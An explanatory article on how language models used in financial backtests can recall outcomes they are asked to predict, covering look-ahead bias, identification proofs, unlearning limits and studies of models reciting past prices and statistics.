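# Memorisation and genuine inference in models trained on historical financial data

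## How a model comes to know the outcomes it is asked to predict

A backtest evaluates a forecasting or trading method on past data. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only the information available then, and compares its forecast with what happened, then repeats the process for later dates. Researchers have long backtested statistical models. Many now backtest large language models, for instance by giving a model an old headline about a company and asking whether the company's share price will rise.

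A model asked to predict how a share price responded to a past headline has usually been trained on text written after that headline, some of it about what the price did. The model may therefore reach a correct answer by recalling the outcome, or it may infer the answer from general patterns and the evidence available at the forecast date.

### How analysts score a backtest

Returns are given in percent or in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, such as Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, usually per year, so steady gains score higher than erratic ones. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of error that chance would produce. The usual threshold is about 2, which chance alone would exceed around 5% of the time. CFA Institute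 (2016) describes that threshold as suited to a single test, but people who design trading strategies usually run more than one. Harvey (2015) illustrated the danger of running many tests with 200 random series whose true average return was zero, one of which had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91.

*Linking backtesting with multiple testing* (Raviv) relates the t-statistic to the Sharpe ratio with the formula t = SR × √T, where SR is the Sharpe ratio and T is the number of periods. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, which is one reason analysts want long backtests. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that market conditions change, so a short window may not be representative of other periods.

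### Future data in the input

Look-ahead bias occurs when information that was not available on the forecast date distorts a backtest. In its older form, future data end up in the input. A recent example, from mutual funds, involves no language model.

DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and fund characteristics help to select mutual funds*, used 17 characteristics of American funds to predict each fund's alpha, its return above what would be expected from a standard risk model. They trained their methods on ten years of data, formed a portfolio of the tenth of funds with the highest predictions, and held it for twelve months. They then added a year of data and chose again, repeating this up to 2020. Portfolios chosen with the two best methods, gradient boosting and random forests (both combine many decision trees), earned alphas of 2.36% and 2.69% a year after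 costs. The researchers wrote that they built the portfolios from past data only.

In 2025 Jürg Fausch and five co-authors found a line in the published code that broke this rule. Between yearly selections, a fund that gains grows as a share of the portfolio, so the code has to update the shares every month. It should have used the current month's return, but it used the following month's. Suppose a portfolio holds two funds in equal shares, and next month one will gain 3% and the other will lose 3%. The portfolio should earn nothing. But if the shares already reflect next month's returns, they stand at 51.5% and 48.5%, and the portfolio earns 0.09%. Twelve such months add up to about one percentage point, with no skill in choosing funds.

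According to the investment adviser IFA, correcting the line of code cut the alphas of the two best methods by 1.37 and 1.42 percentage points and left t-statistics of 1.14 and 1.29. The replication also found survivorship bias (a sample that favours funds which lasted), as Swedroe notes in *Machine Learning Can’t Pick Winning Funds*. The original team accepts the coding error. On the page that hosts the code, *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*, Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026) state that the portfolio that only buys funds loses its significant alpha after the correction, but one that also bets against the lowest-ranked funds keeps it. They add that a refined procedure, which includes quarterly training data and quarterly rebalancing, restores the original result, though IFA reports that no independent team has yet replicated it.

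Even a serious mistake of this kind comes from a particular line of code. Anyone with the code can find that line, change one index and rerun the test.

### What training leaves in the parameters

Language models have no such line to correct, because of how they learn. They are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The Georgetown research centre CSET describes the procedure as guessing, checking and updating. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program compares these with the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. This procedure does not separate grammar from fact. To complete a sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*, a model needs parameters that encode something about Kate Winslet. To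 complete one about what Kodak's shares did on 29 July 2020, it likewise needs parameters that encode something about how the shares moved that day.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Models do so more often when they are larger, when the passage occurred more times in the training data, and when the prompt supplies more of the surrounding text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* correctly states that a model keeps no copies of its training text, only parameters that reflect patterns in it, but storing text this way does not prevent word-for-word reproduction.

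Language models also have enough capacity to memorise market data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model trained for the paper, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold about 5.4 billion bits. An index level quoted to the cent takes about 20 bits, and thirty years of daily closes take about 150,000. The same capacity has to hold everything else the model memorises, but repetition probably matters more than capacity, and newspapers, data tables and retrospectives repeat market outcomes many times.

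A model also learns from this repetition to associate events with their consequences. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318%. As *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) points out, training data probably include both the announcement and the coverage of the surge, so a model learns the two together and can recall the surge when it is later given the headline.

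The training cutoff is the date after which no material entered the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which documents a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 as both the training cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates can differ, and a model's knowledge can become sparse well before its stated cutoff. When Qian and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023, its accuracy fell to chance on financial facts dated after mid-2021.

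By early December 2026, a tester has only about five months of history that the training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff cannot contain. By the formula above, a strategy with a good annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would show a t-statistic of about 0.65 over those five months. The long histories that give a backtest its statistical power lie almost entirely before the cutoff.

### Future knowledge in the model

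*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses the term "parametric look-ahead" for cases where the input contains no future information but the model learned the outcomes in training. Its example is a model trained in 2024, which may already encode how stocks moved between 2018 and 2020.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) locate this bias in the model rather than in its input. They imagine a model classifying the sentiment of an authentic 2007 housing article that contains nothing from after its date. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might label the article optimistic, while one whose training covered the 2008 crisis might label it negative. Both models receive the same input, which would pass a check for future data. The problem does not arise in tasks such as counting the article's words, where knowledge of later events would not change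 the answer.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define look-ahead bias precisely. They split an outcome into two parts: the best prediction anyone could make from the information available at the time, and a remainder, ε, that could not be predicted from that information. A forecast has look-ahead bias if it correlates with ε. This definition covers both kinds of look-ahead because it does not depend on how information about the future entered the forecast.

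Information about outcomes can also enter through the choice of training documents, even when a date filter excludes everything written after the forecast. Suppose whoever assembled the collection kept only articles about firms that still exist today. If small firms with poor profits are more likely to close than large ones, the remaining articles will make small firms look as if they did better than they did, and a model trained on them will overestimate how well small firms will do.

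### Exact figures, directions and hindsight

The most specific thing a model can store about an outcome is the exact figure. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that the date was 31 December 2020 and to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021. It chose the correct price, 55.51, from four candidates, and the answer was labelled as a prediction of an unknown outcome. A single correct choice from four options could be luck, but GPT-5 also chose correctly for 59% of the share prices in their sample.

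Most trading tests require only the direction of a change, not the exact figure. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". For Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, again with no other information, it assigned a probability of 0.97 to an increase. Spending rose from 5.5% of assets to 9.0%.

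Diffuse hindsight about a period is vaguer still, because it isn't tied to any particular firm or day. A model may have learned nothing about a given regional bank in 2007 but still have learned, from thousands of later texts, that mortgage lending was about to go badly wrong. That can affect how it interprets tone or which risks it mentions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn that it is unsafe even to ask a model to extract the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call (the conference call in which managers present results to investors), although the task looks like simple copying. Which concerns seem to count as risks depends partly on which ones came true. This grade is the hardest of the three to detect, since the output may contain no fact that anyone could check against a date.

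Storing specific outcomes differs from learning general patterns, which a model may properly apply. For example, a company's shares tend to fall when it cuts its profit forecast. A model can learn this from many cases and apply it to a new one without having stored the new outcome. Morris and colleagues draw a similar distinction between unintended memorisation, which is information about a specific dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data.

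The line between remembering particular outcomes and learning general patterns is less clear in finance than in their experiments. The crisis of 2008 happened once, and it is both a particular outcome and the source of general lessons about debt. A general pattern may also have been discovered after the date being forecast. Researchers first documented in the 2000s that firms that expand their assets quickly tend to earn low returns afterwards, so a model that applies this rule to 1995 is using a pattern that investors at the time could hardly have identified. It is therefore sensible to ask whether the knowledge was obtainable at the forecast date, however general it is.

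### COVID-19 in the forecasts of 2019

In an early and very direct demonstration, Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, the opening of each of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019. They named the firm and the date, told the model to consider only information up to the call, and asked for the firm's potential risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, the share was 12.2%. For Zoom, the video-conferencing company, the model listed the COVID-19 pandemic among the risks and mentioned competition as more companies moved to remote work.

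The remote-work remark is in some ways more troubling, since an analyst in 2019 could have written it. To look for such indirect traces, Sarkar and Vafa ran the same exercise on calls from 2018, asking about risks in 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% of the answers about 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the search raised the shares to 19.7% and 26.6%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the word "COVID-19", because firms may have had other reasons to discuss supply chains in late 2019. The 6.8% is a minimum, since it counts only the answers in which the leak was unmistakable.

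They also asked the base version of the model to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, which political scientists treat as close to coin tosses, it was right 70–80% of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, which its editors keep up to date, so some of this accuracy could have come from post-election information in the biographies as well as from the model's parameters.

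### What depends on the answer

Fund managers use backtests to decide whether to trade a strategy with real money. Economists cite them as evidence that news or company reports contain information about returns, and AI researchers use them to judge whether models can forecast at all. Investment advisers also show them to clients. Under American rules, backtested results count as hypothetical performance, and the law firm BCLP reports that the firms in one enforcement sweep over advertising hypothetical performance each paid between $50,000 and $175,000 to settle.

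No training text contains next month's share prices, so whatever part of a backtested return came from recall disappears when live trading begins, and only the part that came from inference is left to cover trading costs. The loss often seems to be large. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which most published trading agents built on language models failed to beat baselines when tested on periods after their knowledge cutoff. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites another, FINSABER, in which much of the alpha vanished under controls for survivorship and look-ahead bias. Neither finding isolates the effect of recall, because FINSABER controlled for two biases at once and the months after a cutoff may have been harder to predict.

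## Why accuracy on past data cannot separate skill from memory

An analyst cannot tell from a backtest score how much of it came from recall, and so cannot subtract that part. A simple betting example shows why.

### Two traders with the same record

Suppose a trader makes one bet a day on whether an index will rise or fall, and each bet wins or loses the same amount. On a fraction q of days, scattered at random, the trader remembers the outcome and wins. On the other days the trader guesses and wins half the time. The hit rate is q + (1 − q)/2. The daily gain averages q times the stake, with a standard deviation of √(1 − q²) times the stake, so the Sharpe ratio over a year of 252 trading days is √252 × q/√(1 − q²).

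A trader who remembers the outcomes of 5% of days and guesses on the rest wins 52.5% of bets and has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Ten years of such results would give a t-statistic of about 2.5, which passes the usual threshold for significance. If the trader remembers 20% of days, the hit rate is 60% and the Sharpe ratio is about 3.2, which would look like an outstanding strategy even though the trader has no skill.

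A second trader remembers nothing but is skilled enough to have a 52.5% chance of being right on any given day. This trader's record and that of the trader who remembers 5% of days are both series of independent bets, each with a 52.5% chance of winning, so no calculation on the wins and losses can tell them apart. A longer record would measure the 52.5% more precisely but would not show whether skill or memory produced it. In live trading, though, the skilled trader keeps a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, while the other trader's ratio falls to zero.

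Economists call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. A hit rate does not identify skill when the forecaster may remember outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a more general form of this result for language models, and their proof also covers attempts to make a model ignore what it learned.

### The forecast wanted and the forecast observed

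Let t be the forecast date and Q a task that contains only information available at t, such as a headline and a question about the share price. Training on everything up to the present gives a model the parameters θ. The same training procedure, applied only to material available at t, would have given it different parameters, θₜ. Write δ(θ, Q) for the answer that a model with parameters θ scores highest. Then:

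- the forecast the researcher wants is Y* = δ(θₜ, Q);
- the forecast the researcher observes is Y = δ(θ, Q).

The wanted forecast need not be correct, since a backtest is meant to measure how often it would have been. But in most cases nobody has trained the model with parameters θₜ, so its forecasts are unavailable.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if training on later material makes no difference to the forecast. The problem does not arise for such a task, because the observed forecast is the one we want. As a practical check, they suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened after t.

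By this standard, a model can probably find sentence boundaries, detect a document's language or copy out names, dates and figures as safely as it can count words. Picking out important passages and producing expectations are as unsafe as judging sentiment or listing risks. Finding similar companies or documents is also unsafe, though the risk is easy to overlook. A model that has learned that only one of two firms survived 2008 may rate them as very different, even if they looked alike in 2006.

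A model can make mistakes even when copying from a text if it has memorised a competing fact. Suppose an old article reports the first estimate of quarterly growth, which statisticians later revised. A model asked to copy the estimate might return the revised figure instead if it has seen that figure many times. Future-invariance therefore depends on the model as well as on the wording of the task.

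### Right answers and wrong answers

Researchers often try to turn Y into Y*, the forecast they want, with an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that no set of such instructions is enough to recover Y*. Their proof constructs two possible worlds that look identical to the researcher.

1. Suppose that the model, given the instruction, answers "up".
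2. The instruction has not changed the parameters θ. It has changed how the model uses them, in a way the researcher cannot see.
3. For every possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce that answer. This is the proof's only substantive assumption, and for a large network with a short list of answers it is hard to dispute.
4. It is therefore possible to describe one world in which the model trained only to date t would have answered "up", and another in which it would have answered "down".
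5. The two worlds contain the same trained model and the same instruction, so the researcher observes "up" in both. They differ only in θₜ, which nobody has observed.

The same construction works for every answer on the list. The first corollary is therefore that the researcher cannot use the model's output to rule out any value of the wanted forecast. Further prompts don't help, even if the researcher chooses each one based on earlier replies. Seeing the probability the model gives to each answer doesn't help either.

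Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is December 2007 and asks whether American unemployment will exceed 6% by the end of 2008. The rate did exceed 6%, by more than a percentage point. If the model answers "yes", it may have inferred a recession from the state of the housing market, or it may have recalled that one occurred. If it answers "no", it may have made a genuine forecast that turned out wrong, or it may be repeating economists' predictions from 2007, which were in its training data, because the prompt asked for an answer from that time.

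Errors therefore don't prove that a model is forecasting without memory of the outcome. This affects claims of forecasting skill, and also research that uses language models' historical forecasts to study their biases, such as excessive optimism. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that biased forecasts may also come from a model that has memorised the outcome and is imitating someone who doesn't know it.

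### Memory that a test fails to find

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that testing whether a model remembers outcomes gives only a lower bound on what it has memorised. A model that repeatedly reproduces exact figures it could not have guessed has stored them, but when it fails to produce a figure, the figure may be absent or the question may not have brought it out. Keeping only the cases where the model shows no memory of the outcome may therefore leave in some that it remembers.

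There is good evidence that questions often fail to draw out facts a model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, then asked about the fact in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage, but without a reasoning step they did not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts when the wording or direction of the question changed. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

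In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found more extreme cases in three smaller open models. They trained a classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The questions were about facts such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label, so the percentage may be different for share prices.

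Given the findings on context, screening a backtest with a recall question can miss information the model has memorised. The question might contain only a firm's name and a date, while the backtest supplies a real headline from that day. The headline is closer to what the model saw in training, so it may prompt the model to recall information that the question did not. Removing the firms a model recognises therefore reduces the effect of memorisation on the backtest but may not eliminate it.

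### Models trained to forget

Another response is to fine-tune the model, training it further so that it forgets everything after date t. The second corollary of Lopez-Lira and colleagues extends the two-worlds argument to this case. If a fine-tuned model no longer gives the outcome, the researcher cannot tell from its answers whether its parameters have come to resemble θₜ or it has kept the information and learned not to output it.

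Researchers who work on "machine unlearning", the removal of selected training data from a finished model, face the same difficulty. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in the position paper *Position* that the term should apply only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. If the data to remove are everything written after t, that retrained model is the one with parameters θₜ. They also note that a model that fails more often has not always unlearned better, because a retrained model would still get some answers partly right. In a market test, a model that had forgotten the data would still guess the direction correctly about half the time. A model that refused every question would score lower on recall, but would poorly imitate a forecaster at date t.

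Even a perfect match in outputs would not show what a model retains internally. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that a classifier can give the same outputs on all the data as one retrained without the forgotten data, yet represent those data differently. In their experiments on image classifiers, an unlearning method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the category to be forgotten to zero and kept it at 98.98% on the others, almost exactly as in a retrained model. But on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the resulting model's internal representation of the forgotten images scored only 0.517 against retrained models. A separately retrained model scored 0.800, and the original classifier, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.580. A different representation does not prove that a memory survives, but the researchers also found that such mismatches made the forgotten category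 quicker to relearn.

Language models provide a more direct example. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tried to remove facts about fictitious authors from Llama 3 by unlearning in English. The model then passed a standard forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. A researcher who tested only in English would have reported success. The facts were invented and added by fine-tuning, so the results may differ for real events that appear thousands of times in a model's training data.

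*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) suggests that small changes near a network's output can ruin its test scores while leaving the underlying features intact. Telling whether information was removed or only suppressed would therefore require looking inside the model.

### Assumptions that restore some inference

The non-identification result is a worst case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues state that the competing explanations cannot be told apart "without additional assumptions", and their proof places no restriction on how θₜ relates to θ. In practice, both sets of parameters would come from the same procedure and much of the same text. The corollary that outputs give "zero information" means only that they rule out no answer with certainty, so some answers may still be more plausible than others.

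The researchers treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign that instructions have failed. This is sensible, but it requires an assumption about how accurate a forecaster could be without knowing the outcomes. Nobody predicts the direction of the economy correctly 98% of the time, so a model that does is almost certainly recalling what happened. The inference is much weaker around 55%, the range that matters for trading.

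Other assumptions allow rough bounds. Suppose the trader remembers the outcome on a share q of days, is always right on those days, and has a hit rate of s on the rest. The overall hit rate is then q + (1 − q)s. If s is no worse than chance, a record of 60% is consistent with no recall and s = 60%, with recall on 20% of days and s = 50%, or with anything in between. Now suppose a memory test finds that the trader remembers at least 10% of the outcomes and uses those memories. The hit rate on the remaining days is (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 55.6%. Some of those wins may also come from memories that the test missed, so s is at most 55.6%. A lower bound on memory therefore gives an upper bound on skill, though it cannot establish that the trader has any.

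This calculation fails if a model stores an outcome but does not use it in its forecast. Gao and colleagues assume more explicitly that the forecast equals the best prediction available at the time plus a part of the later surprise, and that this part grows with the strength of the model's memory. They combine this assumption with a way to measure memory strength and a condition on how the forecast's relation to the outcome changes with that strength. This lets them test whether memory enters the forecasts, but not how much it contributes.

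A researcher can also assume that a model's skill is the same before and after its training cutoff, or that a point-in-time model, trained only on material up to t, is a fair substitute for the larger model being studied. Either assumption gives an answer that the outputs alone cannot. But stronger assumptions make the resulting inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. The theorem is best read as a reason to state the assumption, since an accuracy figure always relies on one.

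### Keeping the sample out of the training data

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask when a model's average error on a researcher's sample is a fair estimate of its error on the wider population the researcher cares about. Their condition is "no training leakage", which in its simplest form means that the training data and the sample do not overlap.

The formal condition is somewhat weaker. For each text, Ludwig and colleagues compare the probability of its training status (included or not) before and after learning that the researcher sampled it. The sample average is a fair estimate if the differences are zero or unrelated to how well the model performs. If the researcher tends to choose texts that were in the training data, and the model does better on those texts, the sample overstates the model's performance. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to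 omitted-variable bias, where an unmeasured factor distorts an estimate.

In one test, GPT-4o was given descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right for 91.2% of the outcomes in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. GPT-4o's accuracy here shows neither skill nor memory, because answering "no" every time would have been right for 92.6% of the outcomes in the House and 94.0% in the Senate.

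The evidence of leakage came from a separate test. GPT-4o was given the first half of each description and completed 344 word for word. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. Exact completion is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but it does not show that the model had also memorised the outcome.

Ludwig and colleagues describe four designs that meet their condition:

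- The researcher uses a model with fixed, published parameters and tests it on documents that appeared after the parameters did.
- The documents are confidential and have never been public.
- The researcher draws a random sample from a complete, known collection.
- The researcher studies the whole collection and makes no claim beyond it.

Accuracy on a random sample of past data does not show how well a model could have predicted the outcomes in advance. Suppose a model predicts citations from abstracts for a random sample from a collection of economics papers from 2000 to 2020. The draw is independent of what the model saw in training, so the result is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole collection. But the model may do well because it remembers which papers became famous, so the estimate does not show how well it could have predicted citations in 2005.

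Testing on confidential documents has a similar weakness when their outcomes are public. A bank's internal memo from 2007 may never have been in any training data, but news of the bank's failure would have been. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the leakage framework on the grounds that a model can learn the outcome from other texts without having seen the document in the sample. The two papers concern different questions, because a fair estimate of how a model performs on old documents can still be an estimate of its memory.

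Even the first design is difficult with closed models, because their training data are secret and their behaviour may change without notice. Ludwig and colleagues therefore prefer models with published parameters, because documents written after the parameters were published cannot have influenced them.

### How little a short post-cutoff sample shows

Testing a model on later data can reverse the results of tests on past data. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected real-time forecasts of American inflation from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although its forecasts in simulated tests on past data had been comparable to existing benchmarks.

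Data from after a model's training cutoff are scarce. Many researchers report a long pre-cutoff backtest as their main result and add a short post-cutoff sample as a check. If accuracy is similar in both, they conclude that none of the accuracy came from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 why a small sample cannot support this conclusion.

Their data include 17 months after GPT-4o's cutoff, from October 2023 to February 2025. Suppose a model makes one up-or-down forecast a month and is right about half the time. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/17), or about 12 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 26% to 74%.

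If a model's accuracy fell from 98% before the cutoff to 50% after it, 17 months of post-cutoff forecasts would be enough to show that something changed. They are too few to detect a modest contribution from memory. Suppose recall raised pre-cutoff accuracy from 50% to 60%, and a long backtest measured the 60% precisely. With 17 monthly forecasts, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the researcher would need about 155 monthly forecasts, or 13 years.

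For the trader who remembers 5% of days, the difference is only 2.5 percentage points. Detecting it with the same reliability would take about 2,500 daily bets, or ten years of trading after the cutoff.

Forecasting many firms at once shortens the wait for a large enough post-cutoff sample. Gao and colleagues collected 7,568 headlines from 2024 alone, which would reduce the 95% margin of error to about one percentage point if the outcomes were independent. But shares tend to rise and fall together, so the true margin is wider. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that when a post-cutoff sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main analysis, and the argument need not rely on the pre-cutoff backtest.

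## What models recite when asked for past prices and statistics

The simplest way to find out whether a model has memorised an outcome is to ask for it without supplying any information from which the model could infer it. In a direct recall test, researchers name a variable and a date, such as the closing level of the S&P 500 on 15 March 2019, and ask the model for the figure. A correct answer can then come only from memory or a guess. Researchers can measure how accurate the guesses are by asking about dates after the training cutoff, which the model cannot have memorised.

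### GPT-4o before and after its cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran many of these tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 now several generations old. The version they used has a training cutoff of October 2023, and their questions covered January 1990 to February 2025. For statistics that agencies later revise, such as GDP, they asked for the first published figure.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
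|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield, average error | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, direction of the daily change | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| Month and year of a day's front-page headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

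The unemployment rate is published to one decimal place, so a model that gave the exact figure for seven months in ten and missed the others by a tenth of a point would have an average error of 0.03 points. Changes in payroll employment are a harder test because they swing widely from month to month. Over the 108 months before the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error on the first published change was 0.00%. No forecaster comes close to that accuracy over a period that includes the collapse of April 2020.

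Nearly all of GPT-4o's S&P 500 errors after its cutoff were underestimates, probably because it kept quoting levels from around the cutoff while the index rose. It also gave no figure for 62 of the 354 days.

The headline test is slightly different because the text itself contains clues to the date. The researchers gave GPT-4o about nine headlines at a time from the front page of *The Wall Street Journal*, without the date. For days before the cutoff, it named the exact date 47% of the time, and its average error was under ten days. A well-read person could also date some headlines, and the model's 21% success rate after the cutoff gives an idea of how well a model can do from clues alone. In a backtest, deleting the date from a day's news therefore does not prevent the model from identifying it.

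### Size, recency and prominence

Recall is much weaker for small companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted American shares into five groups by company size, drew 50 from each group every year, and asked GPT-4o for month-end prices. For 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. GPT-4o got the direction of the monthly change right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than chance. Over the whole period from 1990, the errors were larger, at 11.3% and 24.7%. GPT-4o also declined to give a price for 19% of questions about the largest companies and 36% of those about the smallest.

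GPT-4o's average error was 0.37% for Meta's share price but 36% for Apple's and 27% for Microsoft's, so prominence does not explain everything. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to the longer price histories of Apple and Microsoft, since training data cover older prices more thinly. Share splits may also have contributed. A split replaces each share with several cheaper ones, and many data sources then adjust earlier prices down to match. Apple and Microsoft have split their shares repeatedly, while Meta had never done so by 2023. GPT-4o's answers for Apple were on average 35% too low, which is consistent with it often reproducing adjusted prices. If so, it would have memorised more about Apple than the error suggests.

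*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) measures how much a trader could earn from this uneven memory. The study asked GPT-4o whether each currency had strengthened or weakened in a given month, with no other information, and built a portfolio from the answers. The portfolio earned little before 2008, did well from 2008 to 2023, and was flat after the cutoff. Its best period was the 2008 financial crisis, which newspapers covered heavily.

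A model may also recall one statistic well and another badly. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly American statistics, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. The model's figures for unemployment and consumer price inflation were fairly accurate as far back as the Second World War. Its answers for GDP and industrial production growth followed the recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

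The model's mistakes also contained information from the future. When asked for the first published GDP figure, it gave a blend of that figure and later revisions. Some evidence suggested that its estimate for one quarter also moved towards the next quarter's value, even when it was told to ignore later information. Crane and colleagues argue that finding such traces in a model's mistakes is easier than proving that a forecast is "too accurate", since a capable model should beat some human forecasters even without future information.

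In *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025) asked models for historical stock returns without any context and used the answers to estimate how much predictive success could come from memory. This bias depended on model size, data frequency and level of aggregation, and it was negligible for smaller models and finer-grained data. The GPT-4o results suggest an exception for famous series, because the daily S&P 500 levels that the model gave implied the right direction 80.6% of the time.

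### What earlier prices add

Backtests usually supply some recent history, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated their tests with the two previous prices in the prompt. The average error fell from 36% to 6% for Apple and from 27% to 5% for Microsoft. They conclude that context helps the model recall prices, and that a test without context therefore understates how much the model has memorised.

Much of this improvement requires no memory, however. A forecaster who repeats last month's price will be wrong only by one month's move. Given two earlier prices, GPT-4o had an error of 4% for Apple after the cutoff, when it could not have stored the answers. This is lower than its error before the cutoff, although the figure covers only ten months.

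Accuracy on the direction of change is a better sign of recall than average error. With the two previous closing levels in the prompt, GPT-4o's average error on the S&P 500 rose only slightly, from 0.50% before the cutoff to 0.64% after it. But it got the direction right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after, so it was clearly recalling something in the earlier period. For shares in the five size groups, again with two earlier prices, its accuracy on direction was similar before the cutoff (74–76%) and after it (72–76%), so the gain from context there is not evidence of memory.

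### Newer models

Direct recall has become more accurate since GPT-4o. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) asked several models for the American stock market's return above Treasury bills in months drawn from 1963 to 2022. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point of them. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.94, with 48% of its answers that close. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.57 and 12%, which agrees with Didisheim and colleagues' findings about model size. All 40 of Opus 4.7's answers about the S&P 500 were within a quarter of a point.

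Two controls make it unlikely that the models were just producing plausible numbers. The first used less famous series from the same data library, such as the difference in return between profitable and unprofitable companies. In single runs, no model came within a quarter of a point of the true value in more than 15% of months for any of them. The second control used series that do not exist. Three Anthropic models declined all 180 questions, while five models from other companies gave a number in 295 of 300 cases. A confident figure is therefore a sign of memory only if it matches the true value.

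Company earnings show a similar pattern. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, first used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026 to find the months in which each model's knowledge declined. They then gave the models only a company and a quarter and asked for earnings per share. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. For the same 50 American companies:

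- GPT-5.6-Sol was right 87% of the time for quarters reported before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% for quarters reported after the decline ended.
- GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 52% to 25%.
- Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40% to 30%.
- Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 21% to 14%.

An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered the same questions as a check on whether the later quarters were harder. The falls for Sol and Luna were significantly larger than the older model's, but those for Haiku and Qwen3.8 were not. Sol still scored 31%, which shows how often a guess can succeed when the margin for error is this wide.

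### Knowledge that a plain question misses

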